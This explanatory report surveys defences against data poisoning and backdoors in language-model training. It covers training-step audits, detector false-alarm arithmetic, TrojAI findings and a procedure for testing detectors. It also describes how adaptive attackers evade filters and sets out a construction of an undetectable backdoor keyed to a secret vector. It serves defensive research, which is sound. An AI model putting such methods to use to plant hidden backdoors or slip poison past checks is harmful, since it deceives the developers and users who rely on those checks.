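*Pots* (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2025) proposes checking a model during training. After each step, the developer gives an auditor the weights from before and after, the batch of data and all the settings. The auditor repeats the step but updates only the last layers, which takes about a third as long as a full training step, and compares the resulting weights with the developer's. If they differ by more than repeated honest runs do, the auditor rejects the step. The paper tests this on models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters.

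The method is meant to catch an insider who reports a clean batch but trains on a poisoned one. The auditor can detect the switch if the gradients of the two batches differ enough in the last layers.

An attack from outside, for example through a web page or a contractor, would pass this check because the poison is already in the batch that the developer honestly reports. The auditor repeats the same poisoned step and gets the same weights. The company gains proof that the recorded batches are the ones the developer used, which makes it worth screening them or tracing a bad answer back to them later. Someone who downloads a finished model can't repeat the steps unless the developer saved and shared the checkpoints, data and settings for every step.

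## Testing a detector before relying on it

A detector that catches every poisoned example in a published test may be almost useless on a company's own data, where poison is likely to be much rarer and may look different. The company can still use the published figures to estimate how the detector would do at a lower poison rate.

### From a published score to a larger dataset

GradSentry, which flags examples with unusually even gradients, had the most trouble with WebQA, a set of questions from web searches. At a poison rate of 10 percent and with rare tokens as the trigger, Zhao and colleagues report a recall of 100 percent and an F1 of 71.5 percent. They don't give the precision P, but it follows from the other two figures:

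0.715 = 2P / (P + 1), so P = 0.715 / 1.285 ≈ 0.56

Of every 1,000 examples, 100 were poisoned and 900 were clean. The filter flagged all the poisoned examples and about 80 of the clean ones, a false positive rate of about 9 percent.

Now suppose a company has a million examples, 250 of them poisoned, and both rates stay the same. The filter flags all 250, along with about 89,000 clean examples, so fewer than 0.3 percent of the flagged examples are poisoned. A flag multiplies the odds that an example is poisoned by the recall divided by the false positive rate, which is about 11 here. Odds of 1 to 9 therefore become 11 to 9, but odds of 1 to 3,999 become only 11 to 3,999.

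The false positive rate may change, however. Zhao and colleagues also ran GradSentry on four unpoisoned datasets, and the rates differed greatly. The last two columns apply each rate to the company's million examples.

| Clean dataset | False positive rate | False flags | Share of flags that are poison |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebQA | 10.6% | 106,000 | 0.2% |
| NQ | 0.58% | 5,800 | 4% |
| FreebaseQA | 0.06% | 600 | 29% |
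| CoQA | 0.06% | 600 | 29% |

All four datasets consist of questions and answers, so a company can't tell which row applies by looking at its own data. The lowest rate is also uncertain because it comes from about three false alarms in 5,000 examples. The true rate could be a fifth as high or three times as high.

### When to discard what the detector flags

The company could discard the 89,000 examples if clean examples are easy to replace and the flagged ones have nothing special in common. Web text is often easy to replace, since developers' quality filters already throw most of it away.

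Losing a random 9 percent of a dataset does little harm, but a filter that flags long explanations could remove most of them. The gradient filter behind SafeTulu, for example, removed about 40 percent of two sets of safety training data. Before discarding anything, developers should check what share of each subject, language and source the detector has flagged.

Discarding every flagged example is also a poor choice when the data is expensive. If each answer cost $5 to write, the false alarms alone would waste about $445,000. Reading all the flagged examples isn't much better, because it would take one person about 37 working weeks at a minute each. A second detector of a different kind could shorten the list. If it flagged all the poison and 2 percent of the remaining clean examples, staff would have about 2,000 examples to read, and one in eight would be poisoned. But if both detectors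 reacted to long answers, they would share many mistakes and the list would stay long.

Nobody should treat a single flag as evidence against the person who wrote the example. At this false positive rate, the detector would flag about 44 of an honest contractor's 500 answers.

### What it costs to score everything

Zhao and colleagues report that GradSentry takes 20 to 50 milliseconds per example with a 7-billion-parameter model on H800 chips. One chip would need 6 to 14 hours to check a million examples, which almost anyone who fine-tunes a model of that size can afford. A billion examples would take it 230 to 580 days, and one monthly release of Common Crawl has about two billion pages.

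GradSentry scores each example separately, so the work is easy to divide among chips. A thousand chips could score a billion examples in 6 to 14 hours, which would cost $11,000 to $28,000 at an assumed $2 per chip-hour. That is small next to the cost of pre-training a large model. But Zhao and colleagues timed the filter on questions and answers, and web documents are often longer, so the actual cost would probably be higher.

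Filters that compare examples with one another are harder to scale up. Five thousand examples make about 12.5 million pairs, while a million make about 500 billion. Storing one similarity score for each of the 500 billion pairs would take about two terabytes. Zhao and colleagues note that clustering methods such as GraCeFul may need time or memory that grows with the square of the dataset's size.

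A company can save money by running a cheap filter first and an expensive one on whatever the first one flags. However, the pair will miss any poison that the cheap filter misses. If the cheap filter catches 80 percent of the poison and the expensive one catches 90 percent of that, their combined recall is 72 percent.

### Why published tests flatter detectors

Zhao and colleagues gave every poisoned answer the same ending and tested no poison rate below 1 percent, which is 40 times the rate in the million-example case. When they simulated an attacker trying to evade GradSentry, the attacker had to keep the usual trigger and ending, so the result gives little evidence of how GradSentry would perform against an attacker who is free to change both.

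A much larger test, of detectors for finished models, had some of the same problems. In 2020 the US intelligence research agency IARPA started TrojAI, a programme in which research teams competed to detect backdoored models. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report, count 19,264 models made for the tests, about half of them with backdoors. If half of the models have backdoors, 90 percent of the alarms from a detector with 90 percent recall and a 10 percent false positive rate would be correct, but that share would fall below 1 percent if only one model in 1,000 had a backdoor.

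The organisers gave the teams some models to practise on and kept others hidden. In one round on image classifiers, several early entries from a leading team did very well on the practice models and poorly on the hidden ones, which suggests the detectors had learned peculiarities of the practice set. Detectors also tended to do worse on models from other rounds.

Detectors were also less accurate on weak backdoors. In a round on large language models, the organisers used only backdoors that worked more than 95 percent of the time, and four teams' detectors achieved a perfect AUC of 1.0. When the testers later tried these detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the results varied widely, and the worst was close to guessing. The effect isn't always large. In an earlier round on question-answering models, the same kind of change lowered the median AUC by less than 0.05. A backdoor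 that works one time in five can still be dangerous in a model that handles thousands of requests a day.

False alarms were a problem throughout the programme. Some clean models had learned shortcuts from their training data, such as associating cows with grass, which detectors wrongly flagged as backdoors. Reese and colleagues call these shortcuts "natural Trojans" and note that an attacker might be able to exploit them, so some of these alarms were still useful.

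An adaptive attacker, who knows about the defence and plans around it, is a more serious problem for published scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, studied five filters that remove unusual-looking examples before training. The older attacks they tried all failed. They then designed attacks to evade the filters, coordinating the poisoned examples so that each one could look normal. Adding 3 percent poisoned data raised the error rate of a spam classifier from 3 to 24 percent and that of a film review classifier from 12 to 29 percent.

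These were simple classifiers, and the attacker knew the clean training data, the test data and the training method, which few outsiders would. The numbers therefore don't carry over to language models, but Koh and colleagues' warning that testing a defence only against basic attacks may give "a false sense of security" still applies.

More recent work supports them. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found that filters which caught every example of a standard backdoor caught less than 6 percent of a new kind of poison for language models. The filters flagged clean data at about the same rate, so they did no better than chance. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, a 2026 survey, says that most defences applied during training remain largely ineffective against clean-label and other well-hidden poison. That claim is stronger than the evidence given for it, because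 the survey cites only Koh's study and one from 2021, both older than GraCeFul and GradSentry.

Shared benchmarks would make published scores easier to compare, but recent ones don't serve this purpose. *PoisonForge* (2026) compares attacks rather than filters. It mixes 10 poisoned examples with 1,000 harmless ones, fine-tunes 12 models on the result, and measures how well the attack works and how far its effects spread to other tasks. TrojAI did compare defences, but it focused mainly on finished models and did little on finding poison in a dataset. Fendley and colleagues note that researchers have few standard measures even for attacks.

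### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors evade every practical detector. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved this for an attacker who trains the model, such as an outside firm that builds a loan classifier for a bank. The classifier works as ordered, but the firm keeps a secret key that lets it alter any application slightly so that the bank approves it.

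Their first theorem assumes that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on this assumption, although nobody has proved it. If it holds, an attacker can add a backdoor to a classifier from any training procedure, and nobody who can only query the classifier will find it. The backdoor checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature. Only the holder of the key can produce one, so testers will practically never trigger the backdoor.

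A second theorem covers a tester who has all the weights and the training data. If certain lattice problems are hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can tell the backdoored model from one without a backdoor noticeably better than by guessing. These problems involve finding short vectors in regular grids with many dimensions, and they are also the basis of encryption meant to resist quantum computers.

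The theorem applies to a simple kind of network that classifies an input x by the sign of

Σ wᵢ cos(2π(⟨gᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ))

The software draws the numbers gᵢ and bᵢ at random, and training sets only the weights wᵢ. The attacker replaces the gᵢ with numbers that look equally random but have a hidden pattern: the inner product of each gᵢ with a secret key k is close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then moves every cosine by half a turn. Since

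cos(2π(u + ½)) = −cos(2πu)

every term changes sign, and so does the classification.

This attacker is much stronger than someone who plants comments on web pages or writes poisoned answers. The attacker tampers only with the random numbers, which an outsider who contributes data can't change. The training data stays clean, so a filter would find nothing in it. Goldwasser and colleagues think a backdoor planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, because filters such as spectral signatures find traces of it, but they don't prove this. Their second theorem covers networks far simpler than a language model, and they leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training.

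A newer proof, in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), partly supports their view. It covers poison that affects the model only through the labels or answers of the training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model which inputs should set off the backdoor, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can repeat the training and learn that rule about as accurately as the backdoored model did. An attacker therefore can't use this kind of poison to plant a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn.

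Kaneko's experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters are consistent with this. The attack worked when the secret rule was easy to learn, but the defender could then reconstruct the rule. When the rule was as hard to learn as a cryptographic problem is to solve, both the attack and the reconstruction failed.

This is of limited use to a company because it requires labelled inputs that trigger the backdoor, which companies usually lack. The proof also excludes poisoned text that the attacker has optimised, as in gradient matching. Kaneko states that reconstructing a rule is a different problem from detecting that a backdoor exists.

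### A procedure for testing a detector

Suppose a company wants to screen a million fine-tuning examples, and its staff can read about 1,000 flagged ones. The detector's false positive rate then has to be 0.1 percent or lower. Draganov and colleagues set one of their filters to flag 5 percent of a separate clean dataset. That was reasonable for an experiment, but the same rate would give this company 50,000 false alarms.

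To set the threshold, the company needs examples that it has good reason to think are clean and that resemble the data it will screen. If it has 100,000, it can take half of them and set the threshold so that 50 score above it. It then scores the other half. About 50 of those should also score above the threshold, and a count below 30 or above 70 suggests that the two halves differ or that something has gone wrong.

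The "clean" examples must really be clean. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on removing poison from training data, cites a study in which five defences that rely on a trusted set all collapsed when less than 1 percent of that set was poisoned. A strict threshold is even more fragile. If 50 of the 50,000 examples were poisoned and had the highest scores, the company would set its threshold just below them and conclude that all 50 were false alarms. It would notice the mistake only by reading the top-scoring examples, so someone should always read them.

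Next, the company plants poison in a copy of its data. The planted behaviour should be harmless, such as recommending a made-up brand of tea, in case the copy ever gets into a real training run. The amount should be realistic, such as 250 examples in a million. Souly and colleagues found in their pre-training study that 250 documents were enough for a backdoor. The company should also vary the number and the share of poisoned examples separately, because Draganov and colleagues found that their attack's success depended on the share. If the detector scores each example on its own and the threshold is fixed, the company can score the planted examples separately and calculate the precision for any poison rate, but a detector that compares examples has to process the whole mixture.

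The people who tune the detector should see only some of the attacks. A separate team keeps the rest hidden, along with the list of planted examples, as TrojAI's organisers did. That team should also add harmless lookalikes, such as clean answers with an extra sentence, to check that the detector isn't just reacting to length. In this invented set of results, the false positive rate is 0.1 percent throughout:

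| Planted attack | Used for tuning | Caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare trigger word, same ending every time | Yes | 250 of 250 | 0 |
| Rare trigger word, a different wrong answer each time | No | 140 of 250 | 110 |
| Topic as the trigger | No | 90 of 250 | 160 |
| Bad advice without a trigger | No | 15 of 250 | 235 |

The average recall is about 50 percent, which doesn't describe any of the four attacks. The company should report each row separately and give most weight to the attacks the tuning team hadn't seen. The perfect score in the first row suggests that the true recall for that attack is at least 98.8 percent, but it isn't evidence about any other attack. Because the 1,000 planted examples cover only four attacks, they are closer to four observations than to a thousand for predicting how the detector would handle a new attack.

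The number of poisoned examples a detector misses matters as much as its recall. *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) describes a filter that removed 99 percent of the poison from a set of voice commands but left 54 poisoned examples. In the same study, a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate rise sharply. The company should therefore retrain on the filtered copy, using several random seeds, and measure the attack success rate. It should do the same with a control copy from which it has removed the same number of examples at random.

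Finally, someone who knows exactly how the detector works should try to get poison past it, with only the access a real outsider would have. If they succeed, the company should add that attack to the hidden set and use it to test later versions of the detector.

The company has to repeat the whole test when it changes the model or adds a new kind of data. GradSentry's best threshold varied between models, and Reese and colleagues found that many of TrojAI's detectors worked well on a new model architecture but were extremely sensitive to training settings such as the learning rate.
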